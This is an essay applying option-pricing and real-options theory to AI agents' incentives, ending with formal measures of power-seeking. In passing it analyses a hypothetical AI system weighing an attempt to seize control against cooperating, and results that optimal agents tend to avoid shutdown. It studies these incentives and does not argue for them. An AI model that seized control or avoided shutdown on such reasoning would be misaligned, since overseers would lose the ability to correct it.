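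Taleb objected in a 2013 comment that Ilmanen's article leaves out the 1987 crash and the bank losses of 2008. He accepted that options with strikes near the current price are expensive, and he used to sell them. The straddle results don't count against his advice because it concerns options on extreme moves. By Taleb's figures, an option 12 standard deviations from the current price returns 5,000 times its daily loss of value if a move of that size happens. With about 250 trading days a year, one such day every 20 years would pay for holding the option. A few decades of prices can't show whether such days come every 15 years or every 30. In a 2013 talk, *How Things Gain from Disorder*, Taleb showed 57 years of daily results for a portfolio of remote options, and a single large spike stood out.

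Taleb is right that the data are too thin to prove that remote options are overpriced. They are also too thin to prove that these options are cheap, and the case for collecting them depends on their being cheap.

In a response printed after the comment, Ilmanen denies recommending that investors sell insurance, and points out that its sellers suffer sharp losses in bad times. *Option Strategies* quotes a letter in which the hedge-fund manager Victor Niederhoffer told investors that the funds' entire equity appeared to be gone. According to Taleb, the options that bankrupted Niederhoffer's fund expired worthless weeks later. A seller can therefore go bankrupt before expiry even when right about the final payoff.

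According to Ilmanen, the real benefit of buying options is that they pay out in bad times. This can make an option worth buying even if it loses money on average and the agent isn't risk-averse. Suppose an agent has a position worth 100 and faces a 5% chance of a bill for 10, which would destroy the whole position if the agent couldn't pay at once. Insurance against the bill pays out 0.5 on average but saves the agent 5 on average, so the agent should buy it at up to ten times its expected payout. This argument supports buying protection against a particular danger, but not collecting options in general.

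Taleb's essay also states that five one-year options in sequence are worth far more than a single five-year option. By the Black–Scholes formula with 20% volatility and no interest, a five-year call is worth 17.7 when the strike and the asset's price are both 100. Five one-year calls, each with its strike reset to the asset's price at the start of its year, are worth 39.8 together. The claim is correct, but a buyer would also expect to pay 39.8 for them. Moontower Meta's *The Options Cage* adds that every option contract needs a seller, so if people are biased towards buying, they will tend to overpay.

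### Collecting options without using them

In his 2017 essay *The Trouble with Optionality*, the finance professor Mihir Desai made a different complaint, that people who get used to collecting options put off the commitments the options were for. Monday 8AM's *Too much optionality can be a bad thing*, which discusses Desai's essay, describes how students are usually advised to work hard to have their pick of colleges, then choose a field that leads to many careers, then take a job that lets them change industries. Each step may be reasonable, but someone who follows this advice by default may never settle on anything.

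In option theory terms, these people pay premiums and then fail to exercise. The usual formula for an option's value assumes that the holder exercises whenever it is worthwhile. If the holder exercises only a fraction $q$ of those times, the call that pays 15 on average is worth $15q$ to them. At a price of 10, they should buy it only if $q$ is above two-thirds.

An agent that plans correctly would have no such habit, although it might still never exercise its option if it lost nothing by waiting. Designers could create the habit by accident. Suppose they give an agent a reward of 1 per step once it commits to a project, but also a bonus of 1.2 per step while it keeps both projects available. The agent will never commit, because keeping both available earns it more reward.

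### When nobody sells the option

An agent often acquires an option without buying it from anyone, so what it gives up for the option depends on the circumstances. Suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Having a second end state to choose from then raises the agent's expected best reward by 1/6. Propping open the door to that state might reduce its reward by 0.01, while hiring someone to guard the door might reduce it by 0.3. Only propping the door open is worthwhile, even though both actions preserve the same option.

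Keeping options open may also require the agent to give up specialization. Taleb and Douady list specialization among their "hidden short options", positions that resemble having sold an option. A specialist does a little better while conditions stay normal and much worse if they change. The earlier choice between a specialized and a general-purpose machine involves the same tradeoff. An agent that is sure enough of its task to choose the specialized machine in effect sells an option, and the expected benefit of specializing justifies the sale.

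Fallback plans also take attention, because a plan is useful only if the agent notices when to switch to it. If checking each plan takes 1% of the agent's working time, checking twenty takes a fifth of it. If the plans' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the twentieth plan raises the expected best reward by only 1/420.

In a market, buyers bid up the price of an underpriced option, and competing sellers push down the price of an overpriced one. No market corrects what an agent gives up for a private option like the one behind the propped-open door. The agent can go on holding a valuable option for very little, but it can also go on giving up too much for a useless one. It has to make its own estimate of the option's value, and convexity implies only that more uncertainty would raise that value or leave it unchanged.

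Agents are more likely to find bargains among things that others don't want or can't buy, such as an agent's own notes on which methods have failed. Many others want money and computing power, which are prominent in arguments about instrumental convergence. The price of computing power therefore already reflects what its flexibility is worth to other buyers. An agent that has to pay that price gains by stockpiling computing power only if the flexibility is worth more to it than to them, or if it has reason to think they have undervalued it.

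## Pricing by replication, and why an agent's futures cannot be replicated

The Black–Scholes formula leaves out the stock's expected return because traders can copy, or replicate, an option by trading the stock and borrowing. Replication depends on a market more than any other part of option theory does.

### Copying a call

The call in the earlier example has a strike of 100, on an asset that costs 100 today and will end the year at 120 or 80. Interest is zero. Instead of buying the call, a trader can buy half a unit of the asset for 50, using 10 of their own money and borrowing the other 40.

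| | Asset ends at 120 | Asset ends at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a unit of the asset | 60 | 40 |
| Loan to repay | −40 | −40 |
| **What the trader has left** | **20** | **0** |
| What the call pays | 20 | 0 |

The copy costs 10, so the call must cost 10 too. If the call cost 12, a trader could sell it, spend 10 on the copy and keep 2, and the copy would cover whatever the trader owed the call's buyer. If the call cost 8, the trader could buy it and sell half a unit of the asset *short*, which means borrowing it, selling it now and returning it later. The short sale brings in 50. After paying 8 for the call and lending out 40, the trader keeps 2 and owes nothing on balance at the end of the year. A trade like these, which needs no money and can't lose, is called an *arbitrage*.

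The calculation never uses the chance that the asset will rise. If that chance is 70%, the call pays 14 on average but still costs 10, because nobody would pay more for it while the copy offers the same payoff for 10. Someone who knows about the 70% is right to think the call is cheap, but the asset is cheap too, since it costs 100 and will be worth 108 on average. Cox, Ross and Rubinstein (1979) write in *Option Pricing* that "bulls and bears must agree" on what the call is worth relative to the stock. The buyer's taste for risk does not enter the calculation either, for the same reason. Forecasts and tastes affect the price of the call only by affecting the price of the asset, which the calculation takes as given.

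If the price moves more than once, the trader has to adjust the copy after each move. Suppose an asset priced at 100 rises or falls by 20% in each of two periods, so that it ends at 144, 96 or 64, and the call pays 44 if it ends at 144 and nothing otherwise. The copy starts as 0.55 units of the asset with 44 borrowed, which costs 11. If the asset rises to 120, the copy is worth 22. The trader then borrows another 44 to raise the holding to about 0.92 units, and ends with 44 or nothing, as the call does. If the asset falls to 80, the copy is worth nothing, and the call can no longer pay anything. The trader adds no money of their own in either case.

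Cox and colleagues arrive at the Black–Scholes formula by using many small time steps. Black and Scholes had derived it directly for continuous trading, and in a footnote they credit Merton with pointing out that adjusting the position continuously removes all the risk.

In *The Black-Scholes paper*, Neuberger (2023) imagines a bright graduate student of the time who prices an option by averaging its payoff and discounting it to the present. The student gets almost the same formula as Black and Scholes, but has to guess the stock's growth rate and the right discount rate. Several earlier papers had done much the same. Replication replaces both guesses with the interest rate. In Neuberger's words, Black and Scholes showed what the price "must be", while their predecessors showed what it "ought to be" from somebody's point of view. To replicate the option, a trader still has to know the right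 volatility and trade continuously, which is impossible in practice.

### Risk-neutral probabilities

There is a quicker way to get the price of 10. Find the chance of a rise, $p$, at which the asset would be worth its current price on average. Here $120p+80(1-p)=100$, so $p=\tfrac12$, and with that chance the call pays 10 on average. In general, if the asset's price is multiplied by $u$ or $d$ over a period with interest rate $r$, and the call is then worth $C_u$ or $C_d$,

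$$p=\frac{(1+r)-d}{u-d},\qquad C=\frac{p\,C_u+(1-p)\,C_d}{1+r}.$$

The weights $p$ and $1-p$ are called *risk-neutral probabilities*. They are implied by market prices, and an asset's price equals its expected payoff under these weights, discounted to today. If investors didn't mind risk, the weights would be the true probabilities. Otherwise they combine how likely an outcome is with how much investors want money when it happens.

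*Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance* (Arnold and Shockley, 2010) uses an imaginary village that grows only corn to show how risk-neutral probabilities combine the chance of an outcome with how much people value a payoff in it. Next year each villager will harvest either 200 bushels or 80, with even odds. A bushel delivered only if the harvest is good costs 0.25 bushels today, and one delivered only if it is poor costs 0.625, because people value extra corn more when they are short of it. Buying both guarantees one bushel for 0.875. The risk-neutral probability of a good harvest is therefore $0.25/0.875$, or about 29%, although everyone in the village knows that the true chance is 50%.

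One villager offers to sell everything above the first 50 bushels of next year's harvest, which is a call with a strike of 50. It pays 150 in a good year and 30 in a bad one, so it is worth $150\times0.25+30\times0.625=56.25$. The buyer averages the two payoffs, discounts at 40%, the correct rate for a whole harvest, and gets 64.3. That is too high because the call pays a larger share of its total in good years than the harvest does. The correct discount rate for the call is 60%, but nobody can find that rate without first pricing the call some other way.

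Like a risk-neutral option price, POWER is an average whose weights need not be anyone's forecast. But an analyst chooses POWER's weights, which are a distribution over goals, whereas trading determines the risk-neutral probabilities.

### Trading something similar instead

Pricing by replication requires somebody to trade the asset itself. Trading a close substitute is not enough to determine the option's price. Hubalek and Schachermayer (2001), in *The Limitations of No-Arbitrage Arguments for Real Options*, consider a call on a brand of crude oil that nobody trades, when traders can buy and sell another brand whose price moves almost in step with it. Both prices fluctuate like the stock in the Black–Scholes model. They prove that unless the two prices are perfectly correlated, *any* positive price for the call is consistent with the absence of arbitrage.

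For example, suppose the traded brand goes from 100 to either 120 or 80, and the untraded brand nearly always does the same. Someone offers a call on the untraded brand, with a strike of 100, for 1. A trader who buys it, shorts half a unit of the traded brand and lends 40 has 9 left over, and usually keeps it. But if the traded brand rises while the untraded one falls, the trader owes 20 and loses 11 overall. The trade is a very good bet if such mismatches are rare, but it isn't an arbitrage as long as they are possible. Ruling out arbitrage therefore only narrows the call's price to between 0 and 20.

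In the full model the untraded brand's price has no upper limit, so the call's price has none either. The traded brand's price fixes that brand's growth rate under the risk-neutral probabilities. It does not restrict the untraded brand's growth, because part of the untraded brand's movement is independent of anything traders can buy. The call's price can therefore range from close to zero, if the untraded brand is assumed to shrink, to very high, if it is assumed to grow quickly.

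Hubalek and Schachermayer call the result economically absurd, since nobody would sell such a call for a thousandth of the oil's price or buy one for ten times the oil's price. They argue that beliefs and preferences have to rule those prices out, because arbitrage can't.

The substitute's usefulness as a hedge declines more gradually. When the interest rate is zero and neither brand has expected growth, the best hedge leaves a share $1-\rho^2$ of the variance of the call's payoff unhedged, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two brands.

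| Correlation | Variance left | Standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% |

Hedging a call with a traded substitute can leave a large error even when the substitute has a correlation of 0.95 with the underlying. For example, a one-year call with a strike of 100 on something that stands at 100 with 20% volatility would cost about 8 if the underlying were traded. Its payoff has a standard deviation of about 13. The best hedge with the substitute still leaves an error with a standard deviation of about 4, half the price of the call.

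To hedge best, a trader adjusts the holding of the traded brand as the untraded brand's value changes. A trader who instead copies a call on the traded brand, as if the two brands were the same, is left with almost twice as much variance as the best hedge leaves when the correlation is close to 1.

Jarrow, in *The No-arbitrage Pricing of Non-traded Assets*, recovers a single price by also assuming that investors can spread the leftover risk over so many holdings that they ask no reward for bearing it. Suppose the untraded brand ends at 120 in 90% of the cases where the traded brand rises and in 10% of the cases where it falls. The call on the untraded brand then pays 18 on average after a rise in the traded brand and 2 after a fall. A trader can copy a claim to 18 or 2 by borrowing 30, adding 10 and buying 0.4 units of the traded brand, so the call costs 10. This price still doesn't depend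 on the chance that the traded brand will rise, but it does depend on the 90% and the 10%, which somebody has to estimate.

The assumption is reasonable for an insurer with many customers. In Jarrow's simplest case, where deaths are unrelated to market prices, the premium for life insurance is the chance of death times the payout, plus costs. The assumption is much less reasonable for an agent with a single future, because the agent has nothing to spread the risk over. A developer that runs thousands of agents on unrelated tasks might be able to ignore the leftover risk in each, but each agent would still bear its own risk.

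### One gas field, five answers

Businesses have had to decide how much replication matters in practice, because the factories and mines behind real options are rarely traded. In *Real Options Analysis*, Borison (2003) applies five published methods to the same gas field. A firm can buy and develop the field now for \$175 million, pay \$20 million for the right to do so in two years, or walk away.

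| Method | Value of the field ($m) | Value of the option ($m) | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a traded company that resembles the field and use its market data | 157 | 19 | Walk away |
| Use the same formula with the firm's own estimates | 225 | 71 | Buy the option |
| Treat the firm's present-value estimate as if it were a market price | 322 | 113 | Buy the field |
| Use a decision tree and the firm's own probabilities | 474 | 300 | Buy the field |
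| Use market prices for gas and the firm's probabilities for the amount in the ground | 225 | 125 | Buy the option |

Part of the spread comes from the inputs rather than the theory. The first method assumes the field holds 100 billion cubic feet of gas, while the third and fourth use an average estimate of 145 billion. The third discounts at 13% and the fourth at the risk-free rate of 3%. But a firm's choice of method largely determines where its inputs come from, so the disagreement is still a problem for anyone who needs a valuation.

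Borison mainly objects that advocates of the first two methods give no evidence that a traded portfolio can replicate a typical project. The closest match for the gas field is stock in Newfield, a gas producer, but its price doesn't depend on how much gas lies under this particular field. For a textile mill, the shares of other mills might even move in the opposite direction to the mill's value, since a competitor's success can reduce it.

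The third method avoids the search by using the project itself as the twin, under an assumption its proponents call the "marketed asset disclaimer". Borison replies by imagining a firm that drills for an unknown number of IBM share certificates. Valuing each certificate with a spreadsheet model of IBM's business would be silly when the share price is in the newspaper. Borison prefers the last method in the table, which James Smith and Robert Nau set out in 1995. It uses market prices for the risks that have them and judgment for the rest.

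Arnold and Shockley defend the standard methods against this kind of objection, though their earlier draft, *Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of the NPV Rule* (2002), predates Borison's, so they weren't answering him in particular. A manager who works out the present value of an untraded factory takes the discount rate from the returns on securities with similar risk, and so has already assumed that some traded portfolio matches the factory. An option on that portfolio then matches an option on the factory, which is all that option pricing needs. On this view, anyone who rejects option pricing because the factory isn't traded should also reject ordinary present-value analysis.

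Much depends on how closely the twin security must match the project. Borison points out that present-value analysis usually requires only the same sensitivity to the overall market, while option pricing requires the same return in every outcome. Arnold and Shockley answer that the twin only has to match on average in each state of the whole economy, because investors can diversify away risks particular to the project. This is close to Jarrow's assumption, and it seems a fair defense for a large company with diversified shareholders.

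This argument doesn't help with agents, though. A manager who uses market present values can't consistently object to option pricing, because he has already assumed that a traded portfolio matches the future he is valuing. An agent that averages rewards and discounts them at its own rate hasn't assumed this, so it can reject market-based option pricing without contradicting itself.

### What an agent's futures lack

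Black and Scholes assumed that people can trade the stock at no cost, sell it short without penalty and borrow at the interest rate. Real stock markets come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but an agent's futures usually do not. Each missing condition has a different consequence.

The most basic obstacle to replication is that nobody trades the underlying. There is no price today for how well life in the right-hand room would serve an agent's goal. Without that price, the option's value depends on the agent's forecast. If an option will pay 20 or nothing, a risk-neutral agent that puts the chance of success at 70% should value it at 14, and one that puts the chance at 30% should value it at 6. A trader could exploit neither valuation, and no calculation makes 10 the right answer for both agents. Expected returns drop out of the Black–Scholes formula only because the asset's price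 already reflects them. An agent can still work out the most it would pay for the option (its *indifference price*), but that amount depends on its beliefs and its attitude to risk.

The holder of an option can lock in its value by short selling the underlying asset. Someone who owns the call in the first example can short half a unit of the asset for 50. If the asset ends at 120, the call brings in 20 and returning the half unit costs 60. If it ends at 80, the call brings in nothing and returning the half unit costs 40. Either way the holder finishes with 10. An agent can't short half of its access to a room, so its payoff remains uncertain, either 20 or nothing. If the agent is risk-averse, the option is worth less to it than the average payoff.

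An agent that can't transfer an option benefits from it only by using it. In a market, a call that trades at 10 is worth 10 even to someone who has no use for the asset, because that person can sell the call. Thorstad's agent, which wants to be shut down, gains nothing from its access to the right-hand room, however much another agent would value that access. The two agents can't trade the access, so trade won't bring their valuations closer together.

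Traders can also look up what volatility other people expect. The *implied volatility* of an option is the volatility at which the formula gives the option's market price. The one-year call that costs 10.45 at 20% volatility costs 14.23 at 30%, so a market price of 14.23 implies a volatility of 30%. In Borison's example, Newfield's past volatility was between 20% and 25%, while its options implied between 25% and 30%. But no traded option on Newfield lasted as long as the two years the firm had to decide, so even this information was incomplete. An agent has no such quotes for its own futures and has to rely on its experience, which may be short or come from different conditions.

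Finally, an agent's own actions can move the underlying. The copy of the call works because the asset will end at 120 or 80 whatever the holder of the call does. If the holder could push the asset to 140, the call would pay 40, but the copy would bring in only $70-40=30$, leaving a seller who relied on it 10 short. This kind of influence is normal for an agent. It can make its option to use a tool more valuable by practicing with the tool, or improve its option to live in a room by repairing the room. The spread of outcomes then depends partly on the agent's plan, so the agent can't measure the volatility first and value the option afterwards.

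Some of what agents hold is traded, and part of the theory does apply to it. An agent whose plan depends on the price of electricity might buy electricity futures to remove that risk, in line with the last of Borison's five methods. It would still have to estimate for itself whether the plan will work.

The condition about influence gets harder to meet as agents become more powerful. Arnold and Shockley require managers to be *price takers*, meaning that a new project must be too small to change the prices of other assets or the economy's total consumption. When a project is too large for that, they use a procedure that Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed in 1979. Each investor forecasts how the project would change the whole market and works out how that would affect their own utility, and the managers weight the answers by each investor's share of the firm. This procedure uses no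 market prices. Someone using it to judge an AI system that could reshape an economy would need to know how well off each person would be afterwards, which can't be worked out from today's prices.

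## Valuing an option that cannot be hedged

An option can be worth a lot to its holder even if nobody can copy its payoff by trading. If it pays 20 or nothing with even odds, it pays 10 on average whether or not a market exists.

### What the holder would pay

The *indifference price* is the payment that would leave someone exactly as well off with the option as without it. Grasselli, who takes the definition from a 1989 paper by Stewart Hodges and Anthony Neuberger, gives the example of what an investor would pay for land that allows a later building project. For a holder with wealth $w$, utility function $U$ and no way to hedge the payoff $X$, the price $p$ solves

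$$E[U(w-p+X)]=U(w).$$

A common choice is exponential utility, $U(x)=-e^{-\gamma x}$, where $\gamma$ measures risk aversion. Wealth then cancels out, which leaves

$$p=-\frac1\gamma\ln E\!\left[e^{-\gamma X}\right].$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, an even chance of 20 or nothing is worth 5.66, a little over half its average payoff. Doubling the prize to 40 raises the value only to 6.75, and no prize would raise it above 6.93. Two even chances of 20 that depend on unrelated events are worth 11.3 together, so this holder gains much more from a second such option than from a bigger prize on the first.

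Someone equally risk-averse who had to pay out the 20 would want at least 14.3 to take on the obligation. The two people agree about the odds and have the same attitude to risk, but no price suits them both. If they could replicate the payoff for 10, both would settle on 10.

Arbitrage alone allows any price between 0 and 20. *Good-deal bounds* narrow this range by also excluding prices at which a trade would be too attractive for its risk. Suppose traders always take a trade whose average profit is more than half the profit's standard deviation. The option's payoff has a standard deviation of 10, so its price must lie between 5 and 15. These bounds depend on someone's choice of cutoff and require traders who could make the trade. If nobody else can buy an agent's option, the agent can rely only on its indifference price.

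Exponential utility is convenient, but Alexander and Chen criticize it because the holder's wealth does not affect the valuation. With logarithmic utility, someone with wealth of 10 would pay 5.9 for the same chance of 20, and someone with 200 would pay 9.8. An agent that has gathered resources may therefore value a risky option more than a poorer agent with the same goal would.

### Market risks and private risks

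Smith and Nau show in *Valuing Risky Projects* that option pricing and decision trees must agree when both are applied correctly, though some writers on real options present option pricing as the better method.

Traders can replicate the earlier call for 10. An analyst who thinks it has a 70% chance of paying 20, and who has a risk aversion of 0.1, would value it at 9.3 using a simple decision tree. But that tree leaves out the analyst's ability to buy or short the asset. Including it changes the value to 10.

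In most projects, trading can remove some risks but not others. Smith and McCardle, in *Valuing Oil Properties*, apply Smith and Nau's method to an oil field. The price of oil is a *market* risk, because the owner can hedge it with futures. The field's production rate is a *private* risk, because no security's price depends on it.

Suppose a site has an even chance of containing oil. If it does, the oil will bring a profit of 20 at a high oil price and nothing at a low one. The owner first values the private risk at each oil price, which gives 5.66 at the high price and 0 at the low one, and then weights these values by the risk-neutral probabilities. If those are one half each and interest is zero, the site is worth 2.83. This value depends on the owner's estimate of the geology and its risk aversion, but not on its forecast of the oil price. The method requires exponential utility and assumes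 that what the owner learns about its own site doesn't help predict market prices.

An owner who can borrow and save can spread a loss over time. Smith and McCardle therefore add up the owner's *risk tolerance*, which is $1/\gamma$, over all the remaining periods. With ten periods, no interest and a tolerance of 10 in each, the total is 100, which raises the value of an even chance of 20 or nothing from 5.66 to 9.5. An agent with a long future should be nearly risk-neutral about a single modest gamble if it can move resources between periods, but an agent on its last step has no later periods over which to spread a loss.

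### Waiting without a hedge

*Valuing the option to invest in an incomplete market* (Henderson, 2007) derives an investment rule for a risk-averse owner with no deadline. As before, the owner pays a cost $I$ when the project's value $V$ first reaches a threshold $C$, and receives that value at once.

The case with no hedge and zero interest is the easiest to follow. The factor $(V/C)^\beta$ from the earlier rule is then simply the chance that the project ever reaches the threshold. The right to invest is therefore a gamble that pays $C-I$ with that chance and nothing otherwise, so its indifference price is

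$$F(V)=-\frac1\gamma\ln\!\left[1-\left(\frac VC\right)^{\beta}\left(1-e^{-\gamma(C-I)}\right)\right].$$

Choosing $C$ to make this as large as possible gives

$$C^*-I=\frac1\gamma\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\gamma\,C^*}{\beta}\right),\qquad \beta=1+\frac{2\delta}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\delta$ is again the payout rate and $\sigma$ the volatility. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the right side of the first equation approaches $C^*/\beta$, which brings back the standard threshold of $\beta/(\beta-1)$ times the cost.

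For a project that costs 100, with a payout rate of 4% and volatility of 20%:

| Risk aversion γ | Invest when value reaches | Value of the right when the project is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 14.8 |
| 0.01 | 138 | 12.8 |
| 0.1 | 116 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 104 | 2.1 |

A risk-averse owner invests sooner because investing ends the uncertainty. The right to wait has some value at any level of risk aversion, but a very risk-averse owner nearly follows the simple present-value rule of investing as soon as the project is worth more than 100.

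A partial hedge reduces this effect. If the owner can trade an asset whose returns have correlation $\rho$ with the project's, and the payout rate stays the same, the rule still holds with $\gamma(1-\rho^2)$ in place of $\gamma$. At a correlation of 0.99, a risk aversion of 0.1 has the same effect as one of 0.002 without the hedge, and the threshold rises from 116 to 147.

Grasselli calculates the same thresholds for an owner with ten years to decide. They are 1.15 times the cost with no hedge and 1.42 times at a correlation of 0.99. If the project costs 100, this owner is risk-averse enough to pay only 5.66 for an even chance of 20. Even such a cautious owner still demands a 15% margin over cost when it can hedge nothing.

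Following the standard rule anyway can be expensive. In one of Henderson's examples, with a correlation of 0.75, the owner should invest once the project is worth 1.29 times its cost. An owner who at that point holds out for the standard threshold of 1.5 loses about a fifth of the option's value.

### Acting when the standard theory says never

Merton's result that nobody should exercise a call early if the asset pays nothing out doesn't hold for a risk-averse owner who can't hedge. At a payout rate of zero, this owner invests at a threshold of 126 if their risk aversion is 0.1. Even at a risk aversion of 0.001, the threshold is finite, at 516.

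Henderson finds that the owner may invest even when the payout rate is negative, that is, when the project's value grows faster on average than the return the owner requires. If interest is zero, volatility is 20% and the project grows 1% a year on average, a few very large gains pull up the average while the median value falls by about 1% a year. The project may never reach a high threshold, so the cautious owner invests at 133. If average growth were above 2%, the project would be certain to reach every threshold eventually, and the owner would keep waiting.

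Henderson argues that this case could arise in practice. Biotechnology stocks returned about 13% a year from 1994 to 2005 with volatility of 45%, and an index of drug companies could have hedged only a small part of that risk. If the payoff from selling a new drug technology behaved similarly, an owner who didn't mind the unhedgeable risk should never sell, while a risk-averse owner should sell once the price was high enough.

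More volatility can also make this owner act sooner. For the same project cost and a risk aversion of 0.1, with no hedge:

| Payout rate | Threshold at 20% volatility | Threshold at 40% | Value of the right at 20% | Value at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 116 | 122 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| 0% | 126 | 126 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| −1% | 133 | 127 | 18.0 | 14.1 |

In the last row, higher volatility leaves average growth at 1% but makes it depend on rarer, larger gains. A risk-neutral owner would care only about the average, but the cautious owner gets little extra from a huge gain and is hurt by the lower chance of a moderate one. With a ten-year deadline and a low payout rate, Grasselli finds that the threshold first rises with volatility and then falls sharply.

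Ewald and Taub (2022), in *Real options, risk aversion and markets*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion by valuing the option as stock market investors would. In their model, investors earn no premium for risks unrelated to the market as a whole, so unhedgeable risk always raises the threshold, as in standard theory. Market risk can lower both the threshold and the option's value by raising the required return. With their figures for a vaccine patent that costs 100 to develop, the threshold falls from 341 to 200 as the correlation with the market rises from 0 to 1, whereas in Henderson's model it would rise.

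This disagreement arises partly because the models hold different things fixed. Ewald and Taub fix the project's growth, so a higher correlation raises the required return and with it the payout rate, while Henderson and Grasselli fix the payout rate. The rest of the disagreement is about whose valuation counts. A company that answers to shareholders has reason to use the market's valuation, but an agent that trades nothing and bears its own risk is closer to Henderson's owner with no hedge.

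### When acting does not end the risk

Henderson's owner escapes the risk by investing, because the project pays out at once. *Investment, Consumption, and Hedging under Incomplete Markets* (Miao and Wang, 2007) compares this immediate payoff with a project that pays a fluctuating income forever. Its example is a landowner who can build and then either sell the building or keep it and collect the rent.

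If the landowner will sell, risk aversion makes building earlier worthwhile, as in Henderson's model. Suppose the sale price rises by $\alpha$ a year on average and has volatility $\sigma$, both in units of money. With no hedge and small $\sigma$, the landowner should build when the price reaches approximately

$$I+\frac{\alpha}{r}+\left(\frac1\alpha-\gamma\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The $1/\alpha$ term is the usual effect of volatility, which favors waiting, and the $\gamma$ term is the effect of risk aversion, which favors acting. At a risk aversion of 0.1, more volatility delays building if the price rises by 5 a year but brings it forward if the price rises by 20 a year.

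If the landowner will keep the building, risk also lowers the value of having built. At 5% interest, rent of 5 a year with no expected growth is worth 100 to a risk-neutral owner. If the rent has a yearly volatility of 1, an owner with a risk aversion of 0.1 values it at only 80. Miao and Wang find that, to a first approximation, this loss cancels out the fall in the value of waiting. A closer approximation shows that the value of building falls by more, so risk aversion delays the decision slightly.

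How caution affects when an agent acts depends on whether acting ends the risk. A cautious agent that can move to a secure state and stay there should do so early. If acting would leave it in charge of something that might break down or come under attack, the risk continues, and caution gives it little reason to hurry.

### Resources and rewards

Whether an agent loses anything by lacking a hedge depends on how its reward varies with its resources. Suppose an agent has an even chance of getting 20 units of a resource or none. A hedge at fair odds would turn this into 10 units for certain. If the agent's reward is proportional to its resources, the two are equally good, so it loses nothing without the hedge. If its reward is the square root of its resources, it gets an average reward of 2.24 from the gamble and 3.16 from the hedged position. The gamble is then worth only as much as getting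 5 units for certain.

If the amounts are rewards instead of resources, an even chance of 20 or nothing is worth 10 to any agent that maximizes expected reward. The reward function already accounts for any diminishing returns to resources, so a further discount for risk would count them twice.

The difference matters for the earlier example of an AI system that would gain 10 on average by trying to seize control. Suppose the figures in that example, 100 for cooperation and 160 or 60 for the attempt, were amounts of resources instead of how much the system valued each outcome. If the system had exponential utility over resources with a risk aversion of 0.1, it would value the attempt the same as a certain 67, so it would keep cooperating for 100.

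An agent's attitude to risk in its resources can be hard to predict from its goal. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values each one equally, may still have diminishing returns to wire. If its machine can process only 15 units, an even chance of 20 units, and otherwise nothing, is worth no more to it than 7.5 certain units. But if it needs all 20 units to make anything, it should choose the gamble over 19 certain units. Physical limits like these could make an agent cautious or reckless even if nobody designed it to be.

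An agent that is cautious about resources would often do best to sell its option to a less risk-averse buyer. In the investment example with a risk aversion of 0.1, the agent invests when the project is worth 116, for a gain of 16. At that point, a risk-neutral buyer would pay 23 for the option. If the agent can't sell and the project is worth 100, it should pay at most 7.2 to keep the option, while a risk-neutral agent would pay up to 14.8.

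## Ranking an agent's positions by power without market prices

An agent that knows its own goal can value its position even when it can't hedge or sell. An observer who wants to predict the agent's behavior without knowing its goal has to rank positions for agents in general. POWER gives such a ranking. It measures how well an optimal agent could do from a state, averaged over possible goals. Someone has to choose the weights on those goals, because no market supplies them.

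### The ranking depends on the goals

POWER depends on the reward distribution, as Turner and colleagues point out. In the two-room example, every state's reward was uniform between 0 and 1, and shutdown's POWER of 0.5 was lower than that of either room. If shutdown's reward is instead uniform between 0.5 and 1, and the other rewards stay the same, its POWER rises to 0.75 and shutdown ranks above both rooms.

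The remedy is to look for rankings that hold under most *permutations* of a distribution, which keep the same rewards but change which states get them. For example, a goal might give one state a reward of 3, another a reward of 2, and the other six nothing. There are 56 ways to assign these rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$, we can count how many of the 56 goals give one state more POWER than another. "Left" means the place in the left-hand room where the agent can stay, and "right" means a place in the right-hand room.

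| Comparison | Goals favoring the first | Goals favoring the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right against left | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Left against shutdown | 23 | 13 | 20 |
| Right against shutdown | 24 | 12 | 20 |

Right always does at least as well as left in a count like this, whatever rewards we start with. On the left, the agent can stay where it is or keep alternating between the two places. On the right, it can do both of these or move to the other place and stay there. So if a goal favors left, swapping the rewards of the two rooms produces a goal that favors right. Turner and colleagues prove that this holds for any distribution over goals and any discount rate, if one state's possible futures contain a relabeled copy of the other's. They also prove a similar result about actions, which here means that going right is optimal for at least as many permutations as going left.

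Exact copies are rare outside toy worlds. For an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, Turner and colleagues need only compare the sets of states where it could end up. Such an agent tends not to end up in any given state if it has several others to choose from. This applies to shutdown, but equally to standing still in one particular spot in a room.

The comparisons are also only pairwise. In the table, right beats left and left beats shutdown, but only 6 of the 56 goals put all three in that order without ties. Counting permutations also amounts to treating them as equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the fact that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

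### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney tries to avoid assuming a particular distribution over goals. In his decision trees, each position gives an agent a set of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about through its later choices. A "random agent" maximizes expected utility, and its utilities come from some unknown distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely that assignment of utilities is, every range of utilities must be possible, and the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero.

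He then defines four ways in which position X could give more power than position Y, and proves what each implies about a random agent that must choose between them.

| X's lotteries | The random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| Include all of Y's and some others | More likely to be X than Y |
| Extend beyond Y's in every direction | X, with probability 1 |
| Include a relabeled copy of Y's and some others | At least as likely to be X as Y |
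| Extend in every direction beyond a relabeled copy of Y's | More likely to be X than Y |

Suppose position X offers a choice between outcomes A and B, while position Y offers only A. If utilities are independent and uniform, half of agents prefer B and choose X. The other half prefer A, which both positions offer, so they choose between the positions at random. An agent therefore chooses X with probability 3/4.

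For the stronger version, suppose Y gives three outcomes an equal chance, and X lets the agent move up to 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the three outcomes gains from this. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 expects 0.5 at Y and 0.6 at X. It would give up Y for a gamble that leads to X but has up to a one-in-six chance of giving it its worst outcome instead.

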